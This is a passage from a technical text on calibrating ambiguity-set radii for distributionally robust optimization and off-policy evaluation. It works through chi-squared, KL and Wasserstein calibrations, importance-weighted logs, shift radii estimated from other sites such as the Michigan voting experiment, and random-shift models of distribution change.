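Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compares this radius with the one needed for the ball to contain $P$. If outcomes fall into $k$ categories, containing $P$ with 95% confidence requires the quantile with $k-1$ degrees of freedom instead of one. In each of 1,000 simulations, Lam used 30 observations of demand to compute an interval intended to contain a retailer's expected loss 95% of the time. With the larger radius, the interval contained the expected loss 99.6% of the time with five categories and practically always with ten or more. With one degree of freedom, coverage was between 94% and about 95% regardless of the number of categories, as good as that of the textbook interval from the central limit theorem.

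Lam's smaller ball usually doesn't contain $P$, and with continuous demand it never does. The bound still works because it only requires one distribution in the ball to have an average cost at least as high as the true one. Since the analyst is estimating a single number, one degree of freedom is enough. Including the other $k-2$ enlarges the ball to provide protection that the certificate doesn't use.

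The link with the central limit theorem follows from the KL formula for $C(r)$. For a small radius the optimal $\lambda$ is small, and $\log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lambda\,\text{cost})]$ is close to $\lambda$ times the mean plus $\lambda^2/2$ times the variance. Minimising over $\lambda$ then gives

$$C(r) \approx \mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}] + \sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\text{cost})}.$$

With $r = 3.84/(2n)$, the second term is 1.96 standard errors. In the running example, the radius is $3.84/4000 = 0.00096$ and the bound is about 6.0%. Swapping the arguments of the divergence, as Lam does, also gives 6.0%. The chi-squared divergence requires a radius of $3.84/n$, twice as large, to give nearly the same bound.

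The quantile 3.84 is for a two-sided interval, which misses 2.5% of the time on each side, so 6.0% is a 97.5% upper bound. A 95% upper bound uses the quantile 2.71, which gives a radius of 0.00068 and a bound of 5.8%, the figure the first section reported for the same log.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2021), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, establish the same chi-squared calibration for a broad family of divergences and extend it to the optimal value of a decision problem and to some kinds of dependent data.

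This calibration relies on a large-sample result and breaks down when failures are very rare. If the 2,000 episodes had contained no failures, every reweighting of the log would have a failure rate of zero, so the bound would be zero at any radius. An exact calculation for a proportion would instead give a 95% upper bound of 0.15%.

It also assumes that the analyst chose the policy without looking at the log. If the analyst used the log to pick the best of 20 policies, the chosen policy's estimated cost is probably too low, and one degree of freedom is no longer enough. A crude fix is to divide the 5% error among the 20 policies, which raises the quantile from 3.84 to about 9.1 and the bound from 6.0% to 6.5%. Lam gives a sharper calibration for the general problem, in which the bound must hold for every candidate decision at once, based on the likely maximum of a family of chi-squared variables.

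Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) extend the idea to Wasserstein distances in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. Their profile function measures how far the empirical distribution has to move before the true parameter becomes optimal for the problem, and they set the radius to a quantile of that distance. The radius, measured as a distance rather than a squared distance, generally shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. The calculation is short for one known cost function. In the running example, the distance is the change in the failure rate, so the radius is 1.96 standard errors of that rate, or 0.0096.

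| What the set has to cover | Distance | Radius for 2,000 episodes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution of costs between 0 and 1 | Wasserstein, p = 1 | 0.030 | 8.0% |
| Any distribution over 20 outcome categories | KL | 0.0075 | 7.9% |
| The average cost | Wasserstein, p = 1 | 0.0096 | 6.0% |
| The average cost | KL | 0.00096 | 6.0% |

### Logs with uneven importance weights

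So far every importance weight has been one. In a real off-policy evaluation, we bound the average of weight times cost, so the variance of that product replaces the variance of the cost. Suppose that a fifth of the episodes have a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 0.25, so that the average weight is still 1, and that 5% of each group fail. The standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.40, and the KL radius of 0.00096 now gives a bound of about 6.9%. A common summary of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is $n$ divided by the average squared weight. Here it is about 615, roughly a third of the number of episodes in the log.

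*Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) applies the chi-squared calibration to such data but admits only reweightings that keep the average importance weight at 1, its known value under $P$. Without this constraint, the margin depends on whether the analyst counts failures or successes, although the two rates carry the same information. In the example above, the two-sided margin from the central limit theorem is about 1.8 percentage points for failures and 6.5 points for successes. With the constraint, both margins are about 1.7 points.

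The calibration fails when the weights are very uneven. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 episodes have a weight of 40 and the others a weight of about 0.61. Each failure among the 20 adds two percentage points to the estimated cost. If the true failure rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 fails. The estimate is then about 3.0% and the upper bound about 3.6%, both well below 5%. A bound meant to hold with 97.5% confidence would therefore fail in more than a third of all logs. The radius formula does not reveal the problem, because the variance it uses is estimated from the same log and is also small.

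Long episodes quickly produce weights of this kind because an episode's weight is the product of one ratio per step. If each ratio is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, the average squared weight is 1.04 after one step and about 2,550 after 200 steps, so the effective sample size of 2,000 episodes falls below one. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) avoids the product by estimating how often the new policy would visit each state and action compared with the log. It puts a divergence ball around the logged transitions and searches the ball for the lowest and highest long-run values of the policy. The radius again comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The guarantee is again for large samples, and it depends on a function class rich enough to represent the policy's long-run values.

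### Transition probabilities

Analysts who model the task as a Markov decision process usually need a separate radius for each state and action. The standard choice uses the $L_1$ distance, which sums the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states and runs from 0 to 2. With $S$ possible next states and $n$ visits to the state-action pair, the radius is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2^{S}-2}{\delta}},$$

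where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing the true probabilities. The bound goes back to Weissman, Ordentlich and colleagues (2003), in *Inequalities for the L1 Deviation of the Empirical Distribution*.

A slightly simplified derivation shows where the formula for the radius comes from. The $L_1$ distance is twice the largest difference between the observed frequency and true probability of any set of next states. There are $2^S - 2$ such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of each set exceeds its true probability by at least $r/2$ with probability at most $\exp(-nr^2/2)$. Summing this bound over all the sets, setting the total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives the radius.

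With 10 next states, 100 visits and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 0.45. Total variation is half the radius, so the adversary may move 22% of the probability to the worst next state. If the bound has to hold for 40 state-action pairs together, each pair is allowed an error probability of $\delta/40$, and the radius rises to 0.52. With 100 possible next states and the same 100 visits, the radius for a single pair is 1.20.

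Radii this large are hard to use over many steps. Suppose a state can lead to a failure that ends the episode, but the log contains no such failure. With a radius of 0.45 at every step, the worst case is a 22% chance of failure per step, and 92% of episodes fail within ten steps. Halving the radius takes four times as many visits.

Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, start from a prior over the transition probabilities instead. They update it with the visits and use the radius of the smallest $L_1$ ball around the posterior mean that holds the required share of posterior probability. With a uniform prior and 100 visits spread evenly over 10 next states, the 95% radius is about 0.32, compared with Weissman's 0.45. If nearly all the visits had led to the same next state, the posterior would be much more concentrated, but Weissman's radius would still be 0.45. Unlike Weissman's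 guarantee, the Bayesian 95% is a probability given the prior and the log. If the prior is badly wrong, the set may exclude the true probabilities far more than 5% of the time.

Like Lam, Petrik and Russel use the fact that a set of transition probabilities doesn't have to contain the true ones to give a valid bound. It only has to be wide enough in the directions that affect the long-run cost. If the analyst knows the future cost from each possible next state, and these costs all lie between 0 and 1, then the analyst can estimate their average from 100 visits with a standard error of at most 0.05. The 95% margin is then about 0.08 instead of 0.22. In practice the future costs depend on transition probabilities that the analyst is also estimating, so Petrik and Russel build sets that are wide enough for a range of plausible future costs.

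### Tuning on held-out data

Another approach is to try many radii and choose the one that works best on data not used in the fit. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the usual versions. In the holdout method, the analyst computes a robust decision for each radius from 80% of the data and keeps the radius whose decision performs best on the other 20%. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this with a different fifth held out each time and averages the five selected radii.

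Both methods assume that the radius affects the decision. A fixed policy has the same held-out cost at every radius, so that cost can't be used to choose one. Tuning the radius for low cost is a way to learn a good policy, and any certificate it produces is a by-product.

In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio simulations, out-of-sample performance first improved and then worsened as the radius grew, while the share of simulations in which the certificate held kept rising. They conclude that a radius chosen for performance may sacrifice reliability.

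Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) explain part of this in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. By the approximation above, a robust method with a small radius minimises the average cost plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. The average cost is nearly flat around its minimum, so a slight change of policy there hardly affects it but can lower the standard deviation in proportion to the change. A little robustness therefore reduces the variance of out-of-sample results noticeably and changes their mean much less. Tuning the radius for the mean alone misses this effect on the variance and often gives too little robustness. Gotoh, Kim and Lim recommend estimating both the mean and the variance at each radius by resampling, and choosing a radius based on the trade-off between them.

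In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to choose a Wasserstein radius for each day's portfolio of 20 American shares. The training objective rewarded radii close to the 90% quantile of the forecast error, but also small radii and good investment results. On 515 test days, the error was within the radius 75.5% of the time. The average radius was 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data, and annual returns were slightly lower, at 26.3% against 27.5%. Without the calibration term in the objective, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. Guo attributes the shortfall from 90% to the trade-off between coverage, performance and radius size, and suggests enlarging the radius afterwards using separate data if strict coverage matters. Even full coverage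 of single days' forecast errors would not establish coverage of an expected cost.

An alternative is to tune the radius for coverage directly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn draw 50 resamples of the data with replacement, each of which leaves out about a third of the original points. They take the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the cost on the left-out points in at least 90% of the resamples. In simulations with targets of 90% and 75%, the certificates held noticeably more often than the target, possibly because the resamples overlap.

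Zhou and colleagues use a related rule in their synthetic experiments. They split 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten, compute a decision and its certificate at each radius on a grid, and keep the smallest radius whose certificate is at least the batch's average loss in 90% of the batches. If no radius on the grid is large enough, they extend the grid. They note that covering a batch's average loss is different from covering the expected loss or the whole distribution.

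The running example shows how much batch size matters. With a true failure rate of 5%, about 91% of ten-episode batches contain at most one failure, so the certificate has to be at least 10% to cover 90% of batches.

| Episodes per batch | Certificate needed to cover 90% of batches | KL radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.021 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.008 |
| 200 | 7% | 0.004 |

As the batches grow, the certificate approaches the true rate and the radius approaches zero. This rule makes sense for somebody who will be judged on the next ten episodes. For a bound on the expected cost, however, it makes the radius depend on an arbitrary batch size. Fifty batches also measure coverage only roughly. If 45 of them pass, the true coverage could plausibly be between 78% and 97%, and choosing the smallest radius that passes favours radii that passed by chance.

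### Adding a shift radius

All these rules certify the policy's cost in the environment that produced the data. The chi-squared bound on the failure rate from the old city's data is 6.0%, but 9.5% of episodes fail in the new city from the previous section. Held-out data from the old city can't reveal this gap. Zhou and colleagues did include a shift in one experiment, where the model was trained on outcomes centred near 0.42 and the target population was centred near 0.57, but they took the calibration and validation data from the target population.

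They also point out a smaller limit that applies even without a shift. If the nominal distribution is a fitted model rather than the raw log, and the model can't match $P$, its distance from $P$ levels off above zero however often the analyst refits it. Any ball around the model that contains $P$ must have a radius at least as large as that distance.

With a Wasserstein distance, the allowance for shift is easy to add. Let $r_n$ be a sampling radius that covers $P$ with 95% confidence and $r_s$ a shift radius. For any deployment distribution $Q$ within $r_s$ of $P$, the triangle inequality gives

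$$W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le W_p(Q, P) + W_p(P, \hat P_n) \le r_s + r_n .$$

A ball of radius $r_s + r_n$ around the log therefore contains every such $Q$ with 95% confidence. In the running example, a shift radius of 0.02 and a covering radius of 0.030 give a total radius of 0.050. The worst-case failure rate is then just over 10%, so the policy exceeds its budget. With the smaller radius of 0.0096 for the average cost, the worst case is 8.0% and the policy passes.

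The smaller radius is valid here because outcomes take only two values. In general, applying the triangle inequality requires a set that contains $P$, which in ten dimensions means returning to the radius of 0.21. When radii are in squared units, their square roots add. Under the squared convention of Shen and colleagues, a sampling radius of 0.01 and a shift radius of 0.04 combine to $(0.1 + 0.2)^2 = 0.09$.

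KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Going from a failure rate of 5% to 10% costs 0.021 nats and going from 10% to 20% costs 0.044, but going straight from 5% to 20% costs 0.140. The remedy is to leave the shift radius alone and treat $C(r_s)$ as an unknown number that the log estimates. The estimate comes from the KL formula, with the log's average in place of the expectation under $P$. Because $\lambda^{*}$ minimises the formula, small errors in it have almost no effect, and the standard error is approximately

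$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}\big(e^{\lambda^{*}\text{cost}}\big)}{\lambda^{*}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda^{*}\text{cost}}\big]\,\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a shift radius of 0.01, the estimated worst case is 8.4% and its standard error is 0.63 percentage points. The 95% upper bound is 9.4%, as in the first section's table. The standard error is 0.49 points at a shift radius of zero and 0.91 points at 0.1. Larger shifts put more weight on the 100 logged failures, so the worst-case estimate from the same log is less precise.

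Adding the two KL radii gives a bound that is too low. Their sum, 0.01 + 0.00096 = 0.01096, gives a worst case of 8.5%, while the valid bound at the matching confidence level is 9.6%. For small radii, the increase in cost grows with the square root of the radius, so a tiny sampling radius raises the bound far more on its own than when added to a larger radius. Adding the square roots and squaring the result gives a radius of 0.017 and a worst case of 9.5%, close to the valid bound.

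## Estimating the radius from other sites and environments

A log from one city doesn't show how much cities differ, but logs from several cities do. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, suggest using such differences as reference values. Someone who wants a result to hold across experimental batches would estimate the KL divergence between existing batches, and someone who wants it to hold across countries would estimate the divergence between countries. For a policy, the procedure has four steps:

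1. Take the logged environment as the reference.
2. Measure the distance from the reference to each of the other sites.
3. Sort these distances and take a high quantile, such as the 90% quantile, as the shift radius.
4. Compute the worst-case cost at that radius, with an allowance for the finite log.

Step 2 has to use the same distance as the certificate, with the same variables, order of arguments and choice between steps and episodes.

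### The Michigan voting study

Blanchet and colleagues applied a version of this procedure to a field experiment run before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. The data cover 180,002 voters in 101 cities, each from a different household. The experimenters randomly assigned each voter to one of five actions: no letter, with probability 10/18, or one of four letters, with probability 2/18 each. The first letter appealed to civic duty, and the second told voters that researchers were watching whether they voted. The third listed the household's voting record, and the fourth listed the neighbours' records as well.

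The letter about the neighbours puts the most pressure on voters and would probably be the best choice for every voter if only turnout counted. Blanchet and colleagues therefore subtracted a social cost from each outcome, rising from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the letter about the neighbours. The result is a reward, so higher is better. A policy in this study is a small decision tree that picks an action based on a voter's age, sex, household size and voting history.

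To estimate a radius, they set aside a random 20% of the 100 cities in a training set and estimated the KL divergence of the voters in those cities from the voters in the remaining 80%. By the chain rule, this divergence is the sum of a covariate part and an outcome part.

For the covariate part, they grouped year of birth into five bands and household size into four, because a birth year that occurs only in the held-out cities would make the divergence infinite. They then computed one divergence for the demographic features and another for the voting record in six earlier elections, and added the two because the two sets of features are only weakly correlated. For the outcome part, they fitted a logistic regression of turnout to each group of cities, computed the divergence between the two predicted turnout probabilities for each held-out voter, and averaged the results.

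They repeated this for 100 random splits, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. They offer the figure as a guide and say that choosing the radius is more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure.

A separate experiment tested how well robust policies do in new cities. Blanchet and colleagues left out one city at a time, learned policies from the other 100 at several radii, and estimated each policy's reward in the city left out, using importance weights. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* gives these results over the 101 cities:

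| Radius used in learning | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lowest city | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not robust) | 0.039 | 0.099 | −0.284 | −0.110 | −0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.099 | −0.232 | −0.101 | −0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.090 | −0.231 | −0.079 | −0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.086 | −0.231 | −0.068 | −0.041 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.086 | −0.231 | −0.068 | −0.043 |

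The robust policies did better in the worst cities and almost as well on average. The differences in the mean are smaller than its standard error of about 0.01, but scoring all policies on the same cities makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.

Part of the improvement in the lower percentiles may come from less noise in the evaluation. At a radius of 0.4 the policy sends no letter to most voters, and the importance weight is 1.8 for no letter and 9 for any letter. In a city of average size, with about 1,780 voters, the estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.034 for a policy that sends everyone a letter and 0.015 for one that sends none. In a city of 300 voters, the standard errors are 0.08 and 0.04. The estimated reward of a policy that sends fewer letters would therefore vary less across cities even if the policy were no more robust.

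The experiment also doesn't show whether 0.2 is a good radius for a certificate. Testing that would require computing the worst-case reward at 0.2 from the other 100 cities and counting how many of the left-out cities have rewards below it, a count Blanchet and colleagues don't report.

### Is 0.2 the distance to a new city?

The estimate compares 20 pooled cities with 80 pooled cities, but the policy will run in only one city, and pooling averages out the differences between cities. Suppose failure rates in the running example vary between cities with a standard deviation of two percentage points around a mean of 5%. A city one standard deviation above the mean has a rate of 7% and a KL divergence of 0.0038 from the mean. A pool of 20 cities has a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.0002. With a radius of 0.0002, the worst-case failure rate is about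 5.4%, although roughly one city in six has a rate above 7%.

If cities were equal in size and their differences were small and independent, the expected divergence of one city from the other 100 would be about 16 times that of 20 pooled cities from 80. Michigan's cities vary in size, so a few large ones dominate each pool and the real factor is probably smaller. Still, a radius for a single new city could well be several times 0.2.

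Grouping the features also lowers the estimate, by the data-processing inequality. For example, it removes any difference between birth years within one of the five bands. Adding the divergences for demographics and voting records ignores differences in how the two are related, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

Small samples have the opposite effect. If a distribution has $k$ categories, a sample of $n$ voters drawn from that very distribution has an expected KL divergence from it of about

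$$\frac{k-1}{2n}.$$

The grouped demographic features in Michigan have 40 combinations and the voting records have 64, so noise alone contributes about $(39 + 63)/(2n)$, or $51/n$. For a city with 200 voters, this is 0.26 if no combination is very rare, which is more than the whole suggested radius. Pooling 20 cities with some 36,000 voters in total reduces it to 0.001 but creates another problem.

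A better remedy is to measure each city separately and estimate the noise. The analyst can reassign voters to cities at random, keep the city sizes fixed and recompute all the distances. The shuffled cities differ only by chance, so their average distance is the amount to subtract from the original figure.

The radius also includes differences in every feature, whether or not they affect the reward. Much of the difference between Michigan's cities may be in resident characteristics that don't affect it, so even a well-estimated radius may be far too large for a certificate.

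### How many sites a quantile needs

Suppose the analyst has measured the distances $D_1, \dots, D_K$ from the reference to $K$ sites, and $D_{K+1}$ is the unknown distance to the new site. The $K+1$ distances are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, which means roughly that nothing marks out the new site beforehand. The new distance is then as likely to take any one rank as any other, so it is the largest with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, and

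$$\Pr\big(D_{K+1} \le \max(D_1, \dots, D_K)\big) \ge \frac{K}{K+1}.$$

A radius equal to the largest of nine distances therefore covers the new site with probability at least 90%. A 95% guarantee requires 19 sites, and three sites guarantee only 75%. With more sites, a smaller quantile is enough, because the $j$-th smallest of $K$ distances covers the new site with probability at least $j/(K+1)$. With 100 sites, the 91st smallest distance guarantees 90%.

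The argument holds for any distribution of distances, but the analyst must measure all the distances in the same way. If the reference pools the same $K$ sites, each of them lies closer to it than a new site would, because the reference includes that site's own data. Leaving out one city in 101 keeps this effect small, but with nine sites it is safer to use a reference that contains none of them. In the running example, the logged city is that reference. It may be unusual, as long as the nine other cities and the new one are exchangeable.

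The 100 random splits in the Michigan study reuse the same cities, so they don't count as 100 sites. The 90% quantile across the splits describes how much the estimate depends on the split, and is not a radius that covers 90% of new cities.

The 90% is also an average over the possible samples of nine sites. If the sites are independent draws, the largest of nine distances has a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) of covering fewer than 80% of all sites. To be 95% confident that the largest distance covers at least 90% of all sites, the analyst needs to observe 29, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

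The error probabilities add up in the final certificate. If the radius covers the new site with 90% probability and the bound at that radius allows for the finite log with 95% confidence, the certificate holds with at least 85% probability.

### When the new site is not like the others

Exchangeability often fails because somebody chose the sites deliberately. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) uses data from the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories repeated the same experiments on moral judgment. The project leader invited laboratories with access to people for whom the original finding should hold in theory. Distances between such sites are likely to be smaller than the distance from them to an arbitrary site.

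Choosing sites for technical reasons can have a similar effect. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) reuses the Michigan data with a handful of cities, most of them selected because they have more than 2,000 voters in the data. The large samples keep the estimates precise, but a radius estimated from large cities may be too small for a small town.

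The Michigan distances also leave out change over time. They measure how much cities differed from one another in 2006, but a policymaker who enters a new city four years later faces that difference plus four years of change. If the data go back far enough, one could include this delay by measuring each site four years after the reference.

Finally, the new site may differ in kind from the observed ones. Blanchet and colleagues recommend their estimate only where the new environment differs from the observed ones in ways similar to those in which they differ from each other. Their example of an American firm entering Europe seems not to meet this condition if all the firm's data come from American cities. Jin and colleagues compared pairs of sites in two replication projects and found that shifts tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites.

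An analyst who suspects any of these problems may be wise to double the radius. But the 90% probability follows from an argument about ranks, and no similar argument gives a probability for the doubled radius.

### Bounding the cost without a radius

The rank argument works for any number that the analyst can compute at each site, including the policy's cost. Suppose the policy has already run in nine other cities with failure rates between 2% and 8.5%. If the new city is exchangeable with these nine, its failure rate is at most 8.5% with a probability of at least 90%. (With finite logs, this applies to the rate observed in a log of similar size.)

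Computing the worst case indirectly, through a KL radius, gives a slightly worse result. In this example, the city farthest from the logged failure rate of 5% is the safest one, at 2%, because KL divergence does not distinguish a fall in cost from a rise. Its distance is 0.0121, which gives a worst-case failure rate of 8.7%. The difference is small only because the distance here is measured on failures alone. If it were measured on contexts, a single city with twice the share of night driving would raise the worst case to 17.6%, as in the earlier example.

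The policy need not have run at the other sites, as long as their logs allow off-policy evaluation. Every Michigan city had voters in all five groups, so it is possible to estimate the reward of any letter policy in each city. At a radius of 0.3, the 10th percentile in the table above is −0.041, so about nine in ten of the left-out cities had a higher estimated reward. This percentile indicates how the policies perform in new cities without using the worst case within a radius, although the policies were learned at that radius.

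A radius is useful when the analyst cannot estimate the policy's cost at the other sites. The policy may take an action that those sites never tried, or their logs may record contexts but not outcomes. A site may also share a distance but not its data. In all these cases, the analyst measures the shift on what the sites did record, then applies it to the log of the one environment where the policy's cost can be estimated.

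Estimating the radius from other sites adds an assumption. If those sites never used a new braking rule, we can't use their logs to measure how much its outcomes vary between cities. The radius is then large enough only if those outcomes vary no more than the recorded ones.

A radius also has an advantage when there are many candidate policies, because the bound holds for all of them at once if the ambiguity set contains the new site's full distribution, including the outcomes of every action. The direct bound holds with 90% probability for one policy chosen beforehand. An analyst who computes it for 20 policies and picks the policy with the lowest bound has the same selection problem as with a single log, and has data from only nine cities to correct for it.

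### Random instead of adversarial shift

The worst case in a KL ball puts the whole shift where it raises the cost most. Cities probably differ for many small reasons, most of which have little to do with any particular policy. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann contrast the two views. For the mean of normally distributed data with variance 1, they give an interval that holds over a KL ball of radius $r$:

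$$\text{sample mean} \pm \left(\frac{z}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{2r}\right),$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 2,000 observations and a radius of 0.01, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.14. The second term stays the same however large the sample. If the shift is random, it becomes another source of variance instead.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler introduced this model in *Calibrated inference* (2022). In a simple version, divide all possible data points into $M$ cells, each with probability $1/M$ in the logged environment. To produce a new environment, multiply the probability of each cell by its own positive random weight $W_m$, with mean 1, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The weights are independent, so the shift favours no direction. If $c_m$ is the average cost in cell $m$ and $\bar W$ the average weight, the policy cost changes by about

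$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (W_m - \bar W)\, c_m .$$

This has mean zero and, if the cells are small enough for the cost to be nearly constant within each, a variance of

$$\tau^2\, \mathrm{Var}_P(\text{cost}), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{M}.$$

The KL divergence of the same shift is about $\mathrm{Var}(W)/2$ when the weights vary little, and it doesn't depend on the number of cells, $M$. The worst case at that radius raises the cost by roughly $\mathrm{SD}(W) \cdot \mathrm{SD}(\text{cost})$, which is $\sqrt{M}$ times the standard deviation of the random change in cost. With 100 cells and a divergence of 0.01 measured on the full data, the worst-case failure rate in the running example is 8.4%, but the actual rate typically moves by only 0.3 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, an upper 95% limit on the new rate is 5.5%.

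A certificate under this model uses $\tau^2$ in place of a radius. Adding the sampling variance gives an upper 95% bound of

$$\hat C + 1.645\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{n} + \tau^2\right)\mathrm{Var}_P(\text{cost})} .$$

The same $\tau^2$ applies to the average of every variable, so the analyst can estimate it from contexts alone. The analyst divides the difference between the two cities' means of some feature by the feature's standard deviation, then squares the result. This square has expected value $1/n + 1/n' + \tau^2$ under the model, where $n'$ is the number of contexts recorded in the new city.

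Suppose both cities have 2,000 records and these squares average 0.003 over ten unrelated features. Sampling accounts for 0.001, which leaves 0.002 for $\tau^2$. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 6.8%, compared with 5.8% with no shift. Ten features don't determine $\tau^2$ very precisely, and at the upper end of its 90% interval, about 0.0066, the bound is 8.0%.

In the simulations in *Calibrated inference*, intervals that allow for the random shift covered the true value much more often than ordinary intervals. The difference was greatest with large samples and strong perturbations, where the shift causes most of the error.

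The 95% means something different here. A worst-case bound holds for every environment in the ambiguity set, including one picked to make the policy fail. The random-shift bound holds for 95% of joint draws of the log and the new environment, but it fails for some environments that the model can produce. It is also unreliable if the shift has a direction, as when Lambros and Melo moved weight from the best markets to the worst in their simulation.

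### Predicting the unobserved shift from the observed one

Before deployment, we may have contexts from the new site but no outcomes. A common method reweights the log so that its contexts match the new ones and assumes that outcomes in each context stay the same. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption on 680 studies, covering 65 sites and 25 hypotheses, from the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1, another replication project. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's estimate from the first site's full data and the second site's covariates.

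Prediction intervals that assumed no shift covered the second site's estimate less often than the intended 95%. Intervals that adjusted for covariates also fell short, sometimes by more. The adjustment often did not bring the estimate closer to its target, and the intervals did not account for the uncertainty that remained. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

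The covariates were still useful for predicting the size of the shift that remained. Let $g(x)$ be the expected cost in context $x$ in the logged environment. The change in policy cost then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] - \mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}] = \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[g(X)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost} - g(X)].$$

The first part comes from the change in contexts. The second is the conditional shift, which nobody can observe without outcomes from the new site. Jin and colleagues, who work mostly with treatment effects, put both kinds of shift on a common scale. They divide the conditional shift by the standard deviation of $\text{cost} - g(X)$ in the logged environment. For the covariates, let $\Delta_\ell$ be the difference between the two sites in the mean of covariate $\ell$, in standard deviations. With $L$ covariates, their measure is

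$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta_L^2}{L}},$$

the typical size of such a difference. On this scale the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger. The pattern depends on the scaling. With other measures it disappeared or led to much wider intervals.

The random-shift model gives a reason for the pattern. If small independent changes affect everything about a population, observed and unobserved, we can estimate their strength from the covariates. The conditional shift should be somewhat weaker in a randomised experiment, because the experimenter fixes the probability of treatment, which removes one source of variation.

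This makes it plausible that the covariate shift predicts the scale of the conditional shift, but the conditional shift can still be larger. If both had the same strength and there were many covariates, the conditional shift would exceed $t_X$ about 32% of the time. To get an upper limit at a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest using a normal distribution with a multiplier such as 0.75. At 95%, that limit is about 1.5 times $t_X$.

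Jin and colleagues nevertheless tested $t_X$ itself as a simple limit. Their interval, the reweighted estimate plus or minus $t_X$ times the residual standard deviation, reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses in both projects. Intervals based on the worst case in a KL ball, with a radius calibrated from data, also reached the target but were much wider. They also tried calibrating the limits on other hypotheses that the same sites had already studied. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were again much shorter than the worst-case ones.

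These sites are a favourable case for the model. The laboratories followed the same protocol as closely as they could, so the differences between them were mostly unintended. Jin and colleagues warn against applying the result when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged participants. A company entering a new market is probably closer to that example than to a replication project.

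### Systematic and random shift together

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) extends the model to cases where part of the shift has a clear direction. For example, a hospital that specialises in older patients will differ systematically in age, while referral habits and many other details differ at random. In the hybrid model, the logged distribution first changes in a few covariates, and then a random perturbation acts on the whole distribution.

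The method corrects the systematic part of the shift by reweighting and treats the random part as variance, because reweighting for the random part too would adjust for accidental differences in the covariates and make the estimate less precise. It reweights for covariates whose means differ by more than random shift and sampling can explain, and estimates $\tau^2$ from the remaining covariates.

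In the running example, 40% of the new city's episodes are at night, instead of 20%. This difference is half a standard deviation, far larger than the differences in the other features, so the analyst treats it as systematic. Reweighting for it raises the estimated failure rate from 5% to 7.5%. Suppose the squared differences in nine other features, unrelated to the time of day, average 0.004, and subtracting the part due to sampling leaves $\tau^2 = 0.003$. The random shift then contributes a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and the finite samples contribute 0.8 points. The upper 95% bound is 10.1%, just above both the budget and the city's true rate of 9.5%. With a single KL radius large enough for this city, the worst-case failure rate was about 18%.

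Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the method on three datasets with different kinds of shift. For each pair of sites, they again made a prediction from the full data of one site and only the covariates of the other, then compared it with the second site's own estimate.

| Data | Why the sites differ | Result for the new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline project: 29 populations, 10 hypotheses | Mostly unintended differences between invited laboratories | Error up to 40% lower than with standard reweighting (on one hypothesis), and reliable coverage |
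| Panels from a study of varying effects: 13 panels, 4 hypotheses | The researchers picked panels that differ | Coverage at or above 95% for every target panel |
| US census data: share of people in each state with an income above $50,000 | Unknown | Lower error and better coverage than reweighting, but coverage below 95% for several states |

Reweighting without a random component had large errors and low coverage on the Pipeline data. On the 13 panels, one of the two reweighting methods often had coverage that was too low, while the other had coverage close to 95%. A version of the new method that treats the entire shift as random did nearly as well on the panels as the hybrid version, even though the panels differed by design. But in simulations with a strong systematic shift, the purely random version gave very wide intervals because it treated the systematic part as random variation.

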